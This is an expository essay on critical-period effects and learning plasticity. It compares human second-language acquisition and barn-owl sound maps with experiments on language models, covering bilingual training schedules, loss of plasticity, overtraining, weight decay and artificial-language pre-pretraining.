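The evidence from deaf signers is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of entrenchment, in which a first language interferes with learning later ones. Deaf signers who had no early language had no first language to interfere, yet they are among the learners with the clearest lasting difficulties. An early language seems to make later languages easier to learn. An entrenchment theorist could reply that the brain was learning something else in the meantime, but would then have to specify what it was learning.

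Maturation is consistent with all three effects, but it doesn't account for how much the first language shapes the second. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (Issam, Winther and Frank, 2026) used eye-tracking data from people with many different first languages reading the same English texts. A language model is a program trained to predict text. It assigns each word a probability, and readers tend to look longer at less probable words. Models trained on both English and the reader's first language predicted total looking times better than an English-only model did, and generally better than models trained on English and another language. So a reader's first language affects how they read English, whatever effect age may also have.

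In people, age and experience of a first language increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. An ordinary language model has no maturation schedule, so it can be used to test two strong claims. The first is that critical-period effects require some innate constraint on learning. A single general-purpose learner that showed the effects without such a constraint would refute this claim. The second is that the effects inevitably follow from successful learning, which a single successful learner without them would refute. Neither result would establish what happens in people.

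### Five ways to schedule two languages

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) ran this test with GPT-2, which predicts the next word-piece in a text, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden ones. They trained the models from random weights on 600 million word-pieces per language, usually for six epochs each. They trained on German or Finnish and then English to measure the second language, and reversed the order to measure the first.

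| Schedule | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| One language only | Best scores | Kept improving |
| Both languages alternating from the start | Slightly worse than one after the other | About as good as the second |
| One language, then the other | Slightly better than alternating from the start | Almost entirely forgotten |
| One language, then both | Worse than one after the other in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |
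| One language, then the other with a penalty on change | Much worse | Partly kept |

The team used three measures. Perplexity reflects how badly a model predicts new text. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the team fine-tuned each model on them before testing it. The models trained on one language had the best scores on all three measures, but they had also trained on twice as much English text, so their lead doesn't isolate the effect of interference from another language.

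People who learn two languages from birth generally do better in the second than people who start it later. The language models showed the opposite pattern or no difference. They also forgot a first language as soon as training on it stopped, however well they had learned it. They still lost much of it when the researchers extended training to 48 epochs per language to see whether the first would become entrenched.

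The first language's similarity to English had little consistent effect. Models had slightly better English perplexity after learning a related language, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, varied almost at random across the eleven first languages. One of these was the programming language Java, which helped with English grammar more than most of the human languages did.

Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the older networks became entrenched because they were tiny, while modern models have spare capacity. The loss function may also matter. Language models are normally trained with one for which the factor a(1 − a) cancels at the output, so a confident mistake there produces a large correction rather than a small one.

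### A penalty on changing important weights

The last schedule in the table reduces plasticity on purpose. It uses elastic weight consolidation, a method James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to limit catastrophic forgetting. When training on the second language begins, the quantity to minimise becomes

(loss on the second language) + λ Σ F(θ − θ*)².

Here θ is the current value of a weight and θ* is its value at the end of first-language training. F is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how much the model's first-language predictions depend on it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Σ sums the penalty over all the weights. The more a weight mattered for the first language, the larger the penalty for changing it.

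For example, a weight might end first-language training at 0 when its best value for the second language is 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². With the penalty, the total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + 2λF). An unimportant weight with 2λF = 1/9 settles at 0.9, close to what the second language needs, while an important one with 2λF = 9 settles at 0.1. More training doesn't help, because the penalty has changed the value that training moves toward, as well as making it harder to reach.

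With the penalty, the models showed both human-like effects. They kept part of their first language and learned the second much less well. Training for 48 epochs per language barely improved the final result, so the penalty prevented accurate learning rather than merely slowing it. Raising λ protected the first language more but made the second worse. The team had chosen values of λ that left the models about equally good at both languages, so the balance between the two effects was the team's choice.

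The simulation shows that a loss of plasticity *could* produce both effects in people, but not that brains use anything like this penalty. It also reduced plasticity all at once, whereas human learning ability seems to decline over years. The effect of λ also depends on the set-up. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, used the same λ as the original GPT-2 experiments in a model with only two layers. The penalty reduced movement in the important weights by only about 6% and hardly changed the model's internal responses to English sentences. They ran each condition once and did not record how large the penalty was during training.

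### Speech models

Children learn language from speech, not text. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, a model that learns from audio without transcripts, on recordings of adults talking to young children at home (*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*). The English-Japanese pair had 106.5 hours of recordings per language, and the English-French pair had 81.6. They saved the model at ten points in its first-language training, from 5,000 steps to 120,000, and trained each copy for another 120,000 steps on the second language, either alone or mixed with the first.

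The test used three short clips. Two were words that differed only in the middle sound, such as "dig" and "dog", and the third was a different speaker saying one of those words. The model passed if its internal responses to the two matching clips were closer to each other than those to the mismatched clips. When English was the second language, starting it later improved accuracy or made no difference. Yet no model that began with Japanese or French did as well as a model trained on English from the start, and those with the shortest first-language training did worst.

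This is negative transfer, but it is not the human age effect. People do worse the later they start a second language, so if the same effect were at work here, a learner who switched after a short time with the first language should have done best.

The training method may also explain part of the negative transfer. HuBERT trains in rounds, and in each new round it learns to predict labels from an earlier version of the model. Koga and colleagues took the labels for second-language training from the saved first-language copy. A copy saved after 5,000 steps had learned little, so it probably supplied poor labels as well as poor starting weights. The models trained on English from the start also went through two rounds, while the others went through three. Koga and colleagues acknowledge that two rounds may work better here, though a third normally makes little difference when a model learns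 only one language.

The models also did not forget their first language as people do. People who stop using a language later in life are more likely to keep it, but models whose training switched to the second language late tended to get worse at the first. Models switched early improved in their first language while training on the second, apparently because they were still learning about speech in general.

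Plantinga and colleagues found less interference with a different kind of speech model, which learned to transcribe about 1,000 hours of recordings per language. For example, they trained models on German and then switched abruptly to French, as in an international adoption. German accuracy fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9%, about what the model could score by ignoring the audio. French accuracy ended at 93.6%, against 93.7% for models that had learned only French. The early German also helped the switched models learn French faster, as they reached 80% accuracy with about 30% fewer updates on French than the French-only models.

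But the German training had left a trace. When trained on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. A model that had started with English instead had little of this advantage. The trace was mostly in the four lowest layers of the part that processes sound. Swapping those layers with the same layers from a French-only model removed more of the benefit than swapping higher ones. Two networks with almost equal accuracy in French therefore differed internally, and the difference affected how quickly they could learn another language.

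Plantinga and colleagues argue that a lasting trace of an early language is not, on its own, evidence of a biological window, since a system with fixed plasticity also keeps such a trace. That seems right for the adoptees' relearning advantage, but it explains little about why adults struggle with a new language, because these models had no such difficulty. In three of four language pairs, the trace peaked after a moderate amount of first-phase training, whereas simple entrenchment would suggest that it deepens steadily as that phase gets longer.

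### From language models to innateness

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects are not an inevitable result of learning, and that their results are only weak evidence for an innate cause. Koga and colleagues go further and infer that innate mechanisms are necessary. But the absence of the effect in these models would show that people must have something innate only if models and people were alike in every other way that matters, and they differ in many ways.

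The learning rate is the most obvious problem. Constantinescu and colleagues lowered it during first-language training, as is standard, and then raised it again for the second language. Pawlak found that such a reset repaired most of the damage from early training on blurred images, so it may have hidden an age effect here too. Plantinga and colleagues avoided this problem by never lowering the rate after its initial rise, and their models still learned the second language well. However, the researchers switched languages long before the models had stopped improving at the first. No one has yet trained models to fully learn a first language before starting the second, without lowering or resetting the learning rate, while keeping the amount of second-language training equal.

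In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each model on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at different points. With later starts, the influence of the first language depended more strongly on how much its grammar differed from English, and interference from distant languages persisted. But total training was fixed, so models that started English later also saw less of it. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of age, although the design is realistic, since a person who starts English at 20 has had less of it by 30 than one who started at five.

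The claim about inevitability also requires successful learners, and it is debatable whether the models qualify. GPT-2 got about 75% of the BLiMP pairs right when it trained on two languages, while people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time. A learner that has not fully mastered its first language might not yet be entrenched. The models also had no objects, people or actions to connect with words, whereas a person's two languages describe the same world.

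Even if experience with a first language plays no part in the human age effect, the cause may not be biological. Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the large quiz study, told MIT News that in many societies people leave home at about 17 or 18 and start full-time work or specialised study. Any of these changes could slow language learning. The age at which people start learning a second language is also related to their education and income, and researchers can't assign it at random. Language models don't go through adolescence or changes in social life, so their lack of an age effect is as compatible with a social cause in people as with an innate one.

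## Language models that learn less readily after long training

The language models in those experiments switched languages only once or twice. Networks trained on a much longer series of tasks often become worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this with image classifiers in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Each task was to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, or worse than one, at every learning rate the team tried.

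In another experiment, a ResNet learned five classes of CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks had a similar gap after a single change of dataset.

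Dohare and colleagues restored the ability to learn with continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of little-used units at every training step. They conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lifelong learning and needs a source of randomness, but their own results are more mixed. On the ImageNet pairs, a simple penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept the networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But the CIFAR-100 network had such a penalty from the start and still got worse.

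### Inactive units, large weights and faulty attention

The success of continual backpropagation suggests that inactive units are a cause. Ordinary training can't revive a unit that outputs zero on every example. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly, and the layers' responses became less varied. New random weights give such units another chance to become useful.

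Growing weights are another suspect, because they can lower the effective learning rate. A penalty on large weights would help to prevent this.

Language models have a further part that could go wrong. Most are transformers, which split text into word-pieces called tokens and use units called attention heads to combine information from different tokens. Each head gives every available token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

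−Σ p ln p,

which is 0 when one token gets everything and ln k when k tokens get equal shares. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call a head "lazy" if its average entropy is above 90% of the maximum, and "collapsed" if it is below 10%. In their tests, a lazy head spread its attention about as widely as an even split over 500 or more tokens, so it did little more than average the text. A collapsed head was about as narrow as an even split between two tokens, or narrower.

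### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether language models also lose plasticity by training eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers, excluding those in the table that turns tokens into numbers). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new samples of English. Each 5-billion-token block is one task, and eight tasks make a cycle.

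After each cycle, the team copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. Vietnamese was therefore new to the model every time. During this training, the team measured the copy's loss on other Vietnamese text every 95 steps and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A lower area means faster learning. The score after cycle k is the percentage change since the first cycle:

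100 × (AUC_k / AUC₁ − 1).

The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, because learning other languages helped with Vietnamese. The 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh cycle, but every model eventually began to get worse.

These changes are small. Before its decline, the 53-million-parameter model had improved by 0.5%, and the largest model by a little over 1.5%. For the 27-million-parameter model, whose average loss on Vietnamese was about 2.7, a 1% rise in that loss means the model gives the correct next token nearly 3% less probability. The language a model had just been trained on had at least as large an effect. This model's area was 2% higher after training only on Japanese than after training only on English.

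Such differences often hid the decline. To date its onset more precisely, the team tested the models more often, but only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese. They smoothed the scores and took the lowest point as the onset. They then fitted a formula to the results,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T is the number of tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters.

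| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

Doubling the size of a model multiplies the predicted onset by 2^0.8269, or about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 360 tasks (1.8 trillion tokens) for a model with one billion parameters and at about 1,800 tasks (9 trillion tokens) for one with seven billion.

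The second of these models would be 22 times the size of the largest one tested. Eight data points are too few to extend the curve that far reliably. The standard error of the exponent is 0.10, so an exponent of 1, which would mean the onset grows in proportion to model size, is still plausible. The claim that larger models bring diminishing returns is therefore tentative. The team also fitted other kinds of curve, which were less accurate at predicting the onset for models left out of the fit. At seven billion parameters, a straight line predicts an onset at about 12.6 trillion tokens, and a curve that rises by a fixed amount with each doubling in size predicts 0.9 trillion.

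### Declines without a change of language

Ordinary pretraining mixes its data instead of switching language every 5 billion tokens, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. These models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese too. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes may hasten the decline, but they aren't necessary for it.

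None of the suspected causes matched the decline in every model. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning was getting worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew while learning was still improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while its learning kept getting worse.

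Changes in the attention heads didn't track the decline consistently either. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million one. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model, but only after it had begun in the 12-million one. Several kinds of damage may contribute, in proportions that vary between models, or the main cause may be something the team didn't measure.

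Directly measuring a network's ability to learn may be more useful. *Local Redundancy* (2026) does this by training a network on random labels and recording how far its loss falls. In the paper's experiments, this drop predicted later performance better than existing measures of plasticity. The measure can help an engineer choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why one checkpoint learns better than another.

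### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Loss of plasticity would matter most in practice if it made pretrained models harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, to follow instructions. More pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and was 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model performed about as well as one whose pretraining had stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens.

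Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". The harm depended on the task and the model's size. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its answers but made the model lose more of its other abilities. They found no such harm in a seven-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

The researchers attribute this to growing fragility. When they added random noise to the weights of smaller models, the same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining. The two-weight network gives an idea of why. Suppose the right answer is sx, so that learning means reaching ab = s, and fine-tuning then adds independent noise with mean zero and variance v to each weight. If both weights are still zero before the noise is added, the average squared error at x = 1 is s² + v². If they have reached a =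 b = √s, it is 2sv + v². Learning before fine-tuning therefore reduces the final error only if s is greater than 2v.

With v = 0.1, learning a strong pattern (s = 1) lowers the error after noise from 1.01 to 0.21, but learning a weak one (s = 0.1) raises it from 0.02 to 0.03. Linear networks that start from small weights learn strong patterns first and weak ones later. Longer pretraining can therefore add patterns that lower the model's error before noise disturbs the weights but raise it afterward. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks when the weights are changed by fine-tuning on a sufficiently different second task instead of by random noise.

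Smaller steps in fine-tuning reduce the damage, but they can prevent the model from learning the new task well. Some models with 30 million parameters did worse on the new task after longer pretraining, even when the team chose the best learning rate for each.

### The learning rate before fine-tuning

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later checkpoints had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate is the main problem. Their argument depends on sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a low point.

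Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is about ½hx², where h is the sharpness and x is the distance from the bottom. A step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so the network can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out valleys with a sharpness above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows a sharpness of up to 200. Moving the weights 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.1 at a sharpness of 20, but by 1 at a sharpness of 200. Pretraining that ends at a low rate can therefore leave a model in a sharp valley, where fine-tuning easily damages what it learned in pretraining.

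No one has proved that large language models behave this way, partly because their optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately. But measurements of SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, fit the pattern. Its learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell near the end. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

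*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It compared models that kept a constant learning rate after a short warm-up with models whose rate fell in various ways. The researchers searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model. After 2 trillion tokens, a one-billion-parameter model with a constant rate scored 1.5 points lower than the best model with a falling rate before fine-tuning, but 0.7 points higher afterwards. In shorter runs, the constant rate's advantage after fine-tuning was 0.3 points at one billion parameters and 1.1 points at eight billion.

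The number of tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. These findings fit the other results if a falling learning rate creates the problem and longer training makes it worse.

This fragility may not be the same thing as the slower learning of Vietnamese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, which roughly agrees with the OLMo-1B results, where the harm began at about 2.5 trillion. The similarity could be a coincidence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain the decline they found, and they didn't test what the models forgot. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained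 models as *more* plastic, because they change their internal features more readily and lose old ones in the process.

### Stronger weight decay

A model's ability to learn from fine-tuning also depends on weight decay during pretraining. Most developers set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied this setting in models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They compared models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient use of computing power, with one trained on 140.

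| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay before fine-tuning | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the clearest example of a model with a higher pretraining loss doing better after fine-tuning. Raising OLMo-2-1B's weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 0.3 increased its final pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the fine-tuned model did noticeably better on the reasoning problems. Even the model with weight decay of 1.0, whose loss was 2.706, did better than the standard one after fine-tuning. The best weight decay values are approximate, because the team tried only four settings for this model and three for the largest Llama-2.

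The experiments changed only the weight decay, so they are good evidence that it caused the improvement, but they don't establish how. Stronger weight decay also made it easier for a simple classifier to identify the topic or mood of a text from the model's internal activity. If fine-tuning can use that information directly, the model may do better because it starts with more useful features, not because it can change more easily. Han and colleagues define plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, and that measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

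The timing of weight decay may matter as well. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a model with 405 million parameters was trained with weight decay for only the first tenth of pretraining. Its final loss was 3.029, compared with 3.046 for the best constant weight decay and 3.054 for none. The benefit lasted long after the weight decay had stopped. The comparison covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether such a model would fine-tune better.

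Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1 throughout. They suggest that a higher value might preserve plasticity, but they haven't tested whether it would delay the decline in their models.

### Slower learning and everyday fine-tuning

Developers routinely fine-tune heavily pretrained models, and it usually works. Llama-3-8B has been a popular model to fine-tune, even though it was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, well beyond the 9 to 10 trillion at which the formula predicts a decline for a model of its size.

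This success is consistent with the formula, which predicts when learning begins to slow, not when it fails. A developer who starts from a finished model has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, and so wouldn't notice that it learns one or two per cent less efficiently. But the success is a reason not to read the results as evidence that language models become unable to learn. With more training, a slower model might have caught up on Vietnamese. Using a smaller learning rate during fine-tuning also reduces forgetting, so developers can avoid some of the harm without a new model.

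Repeated fine-tuning also seems to do little harm to later learning over a short series of tasks. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), later tasks were only mildly harder to fit for language models fine-tuned on one task after another. A model that kept learning for years might lose more of its ability to learn, closer to what the image classifiers lost after 2,000 tasks.

Older adults, too, often need more practice than young adults to learn something new, but they can still learn it. As with second languages, the effects of age and experience are hard to separate in people. Training alone caused the decline in the Vietnamese test, so accumulated learning could also slow people down, but we can't estimate from the models by how much. Experience can also help older learners, as the first few cycles helped the larger models learn Vietnamese.

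## Early training that helps later learning: barn owls and artificial languages

Barn owls are one of the clearest examples of early experience making later learning easier. They can find prey in complete darkness by listening. A sound from the owl's left reaches its left ear slightly before its right, and this delay grows by about 50 microseconds for every 20° to the side. In a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, each cell responds both to things the owl sees in one direction and to the delay produced by sounds from that direction. Together the cells form a map of space in which the directions for sight and hearing match.

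Eric Knudsen's laboratory at Stanford University fitted owls with prisms that shifted their view by 23° to one side. Owls can barely move their eyes, so they had to learn a new match between sounds and sights. Over several weeks, young owls learned to turn to where they would see the source of a sound through the prisms. Their cells also came to respond to different delays between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. A full adjustment to the prisms would be a shift of about 58 microseconds. Six owls got their prisms at different ages, and only the young ones made large adjustments.

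In 1998 Knudsen reported that owls that had adapted to prisms when young could adapt to them again as adults. Three owls had learned a shifted map as juveniles and then returned to normal vision. When they wore the same prisms again, at more than a year old, the shifted map came back. Two adults that had grown up with normal vision adjusted very little to the prisms.

The likely reason is a change in the owls' wiring. While young owls adapt, they grow extra nerve fibres between two areas that supply the map. The normal fibres remain, but inhibition silences them, and a drug that blocks this inhibition makes the normal responses reappear at once. In 2005 Brie Linkenhoker, Knudsen and a colleague found that the extra fibres also remain, long after the owls return to normal vision. The drug does not bring back the shifted map in such owls, which had earlier suggested that the learned connections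 had lost all their strength. The extra fibres are in the right place to support the second adjustment, but their presence alone doesn't prove that they cause it.

Owls raised with prisms can learn to locate sounds normally at any age once the prisms come off, unlike kittens, which often keep some loss of vision after one eye has been closed. Even owls blind from birth develop a nearly normal sound map, so the genome probably provides much of it. Owls that learn a second map when young seem to keep the normal one as well.

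### An old map or a general ability

The owls in the 1998 experiment regained a map they had already learned. They did not become better at learning maps in general, because adult owls still changed little in response to a large shift they had not experienced when young. Similarly, the speech models that Plantinga and colleagues trained on German and then French were quicker to relearn German.

Adults can learn a new map, however, if the shift comes in small steps. In *Incremental training increases the plasticity of the auditory space map* (2002), Linkenhoker and Knudsen fitted five adult owls with prisms of 6°, then 11° and then 17°. According to HealthDay's *Old Owls Can Learn New Tricks, Slowly* (2002), these adults adjusted 53% as much as young owls, compared with 9% for adults that faced one large shift. Trivedi (2002) reports that one adult later adapted fully to 23° prisms.

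The single large shift was 17° in HealthDay's news report and 23° in Trivedi's, but the discrepancy matters little to the result. If young owls adjust fully, 9% of 23° is about 2°, while 53% of 17° is about 9°. Small steps may work because a 6° shift changes the matching delay by only about 15 microseconds, and a cell may already respond weakly to the new delay.

After the adult owls had learned a new map in small steps, a single large shift was enough to bring it back. Young owls learn a new map much more easily, but the later benefit seems to come from having learned the map at any age. The experiments measured only these maps, so they don't show whether the owls became better at learning anything else.

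### Brackets before English

Early training on artificial languages can help a language model learn English, even though English looks nothing like them. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on strings of symbols that follow a simple rule, and then on English web text. The first phase, called pre-pretraining, is a simpler way to give a network useful biases than the meta-learning that McCoy and Griffiths used.

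| First data | Example | Rule | Effect on learning English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One type of bracket, every one closed | Helped |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | Several types, correctly nested | Helped |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | Several types, every one closed, but pairs may cross | Helped most |
| Copy language | 123123 | The second half repeats the first | Harmed |
| Random strings | none | None | Harmed |

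These models had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of English. Training on the crossing brackets first worked best when it lasted 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens. Training on them for too long made the models worse at English. At their best durations, the crossing and nested brackets both helped more than starting with extra English.

The team then trained a model with one billion parameters. Trained only on English, it reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens. Trained on brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about a third fewer. The brackets made up about 0.03 billion of those tokens, so each bracket token reduced the total by about 17 tokens.

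Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model used the same attention heads for English as for brackets. After the bracket phase, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half of the heads. The model did worse than with all its heads, but clearly better than with a random half or with the half that had mattered less for brackets.

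The heads that the model used for brackets therefore remained important for English, but they may have had a different function. In Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway network, the pathway that was stronger early on ended up doing most of the task. Similarly, the heads could have become important for English because bracket training had strengthened them.

In both owls and language models, early learning seems to leave parts that later learning can reuse. This let the owls make an adjustment that other adults did not make under the same conditions. The language models without bracket training could still learn English, but they needed more English text to do so.

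### What the first data must share with language

The right symbols in the right proportions are not enough. Hu and colleagues generated strings that matched the best language in how often each bracket, pair and triple of brackets occurred, but did not follow its rule. These strings were less useful than the real ones. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Training small models on nested brackets first raised their accuracy at retrieving one item from a list of 30 pairs from 10% to 98%. For each of their tests, the team then shuffled the symbols within the training strings that had helped most, and the benefit disappeared.

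Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy fell sharply, so the first phase had helped at least partly through how it arranged the weights.

Researchers agree less about which structure matters. Hu and colleagues think the first language should have hierarchy, such as phrases within phrases, and a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. The crossing brackets meet both conditions. A model can check them by keeping a count for each type of bracket, adding one when a bracket opens and subtracting one when it closes. No count may fall below zero, and all must end at zero.

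The copy language meets neither condition, so its failure doesn't show which one matters. The correctly nested brackets don't meet the second condition, according to the team's analysis, but they still helped. Learnability therefore seems to be an advantage rather than a requirement.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, argue that models learn from the first data to find information from much earlier in a text, rather than learning grammar. They tested the crossing brackets on models of three sizes, with four mixtures of ordinary training data. In all 12 combinations, the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and in seven the gain was larger than its variation between checkpoints. Only one combination had an equally stable gain on BLiMP, the test of grammar.

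In three-billion-parameter models, the brackets raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by 1.3 points, and a task with no brackets or hierarchy raised it by 1.2. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced this second task as initial training data for language models. It uses neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each grid has 12×12 cells, and the rule is a small random network that determines each cell's next symbol from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model has to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

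Another task, called Set, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The model is given a list such as "1 2 2" and has to write it without repeats, as "1 2". Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set fails because it requires only a running record of which symbols have appeared, while brackets require the model to find a particular earlier symbol. The ability to look back may explain the gains, but it doesn't neatly separate the tasks that work from those that fail. Running counts are enough for the crossing brackets too, and the copy language harmed Hu and colleagues' models even though it requires finding a particular earlier symbol.

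Set was also one of the more useful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The amount of training could explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues saw benefits when the first data made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about one billion tokens, or 5% of the length of the main training. Hu and colleagues had found that even useful languages do harm in large amounts, and Set may start to do harm at a smaller amount than those languages.

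Different tasks also seem to leave useful changes in different parts of a network. When Lee and colleagues gave the attention layers new random weights after the automata phase, most of the benefit disappeared. On web text, keeping what the other layers had learned was harmful. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers mattered more for computer code, while the layers that process each token separately mattered more for ordinary language.

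### Whether the benefit lasts

A head start can persist after a model has seen a lot of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens still had about 6% lower perplexity than a model without the automata phase. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens. On one data mixture, a model that began with brackets averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while one without them averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The gain shrank to an average of 0.6 points in a seven-billion-parameter model, though that model had trained on fewer tokens for its size.

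However, the starting weights may explain part of these gains. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the automata experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the random starting values from 1 to 0.02 in the table that turns tokens into numbers. This improved the model without the automata phase by 9.0%, and the models with and without that phase became indistinguishable. The starting scale had a large effect, as in Das and colleagues' image networks, and here the larger scale made the automata data look more valuable than they were.

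In models with better starting weights, early training on either brackets or automata still helped when it was followed by only 50 million or 100 million tokens of English. By one billion tokens, the benefit had disappeared in models with the best starting weights but remained in those with worse ones.

Stern and colleagues also tested whether the first phase is worth the computation it uses. When they cut the English training by the same amount of computation, no artificial data gave a lower loss on English than training on English alone. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of English was a better use of the computation. In their longest run, with 50 billion tokens, neither brackets nor automata improved the loss or the average benchmark score.

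Earlier studies had reported that starting with artificial data worked better than starting with ordinary text, but their comparison put the text at a disadvantage. They reset the optimiser between the two training phases, and Stern and colleagues found that this reset raised the final loss when both phases used ordinary text.

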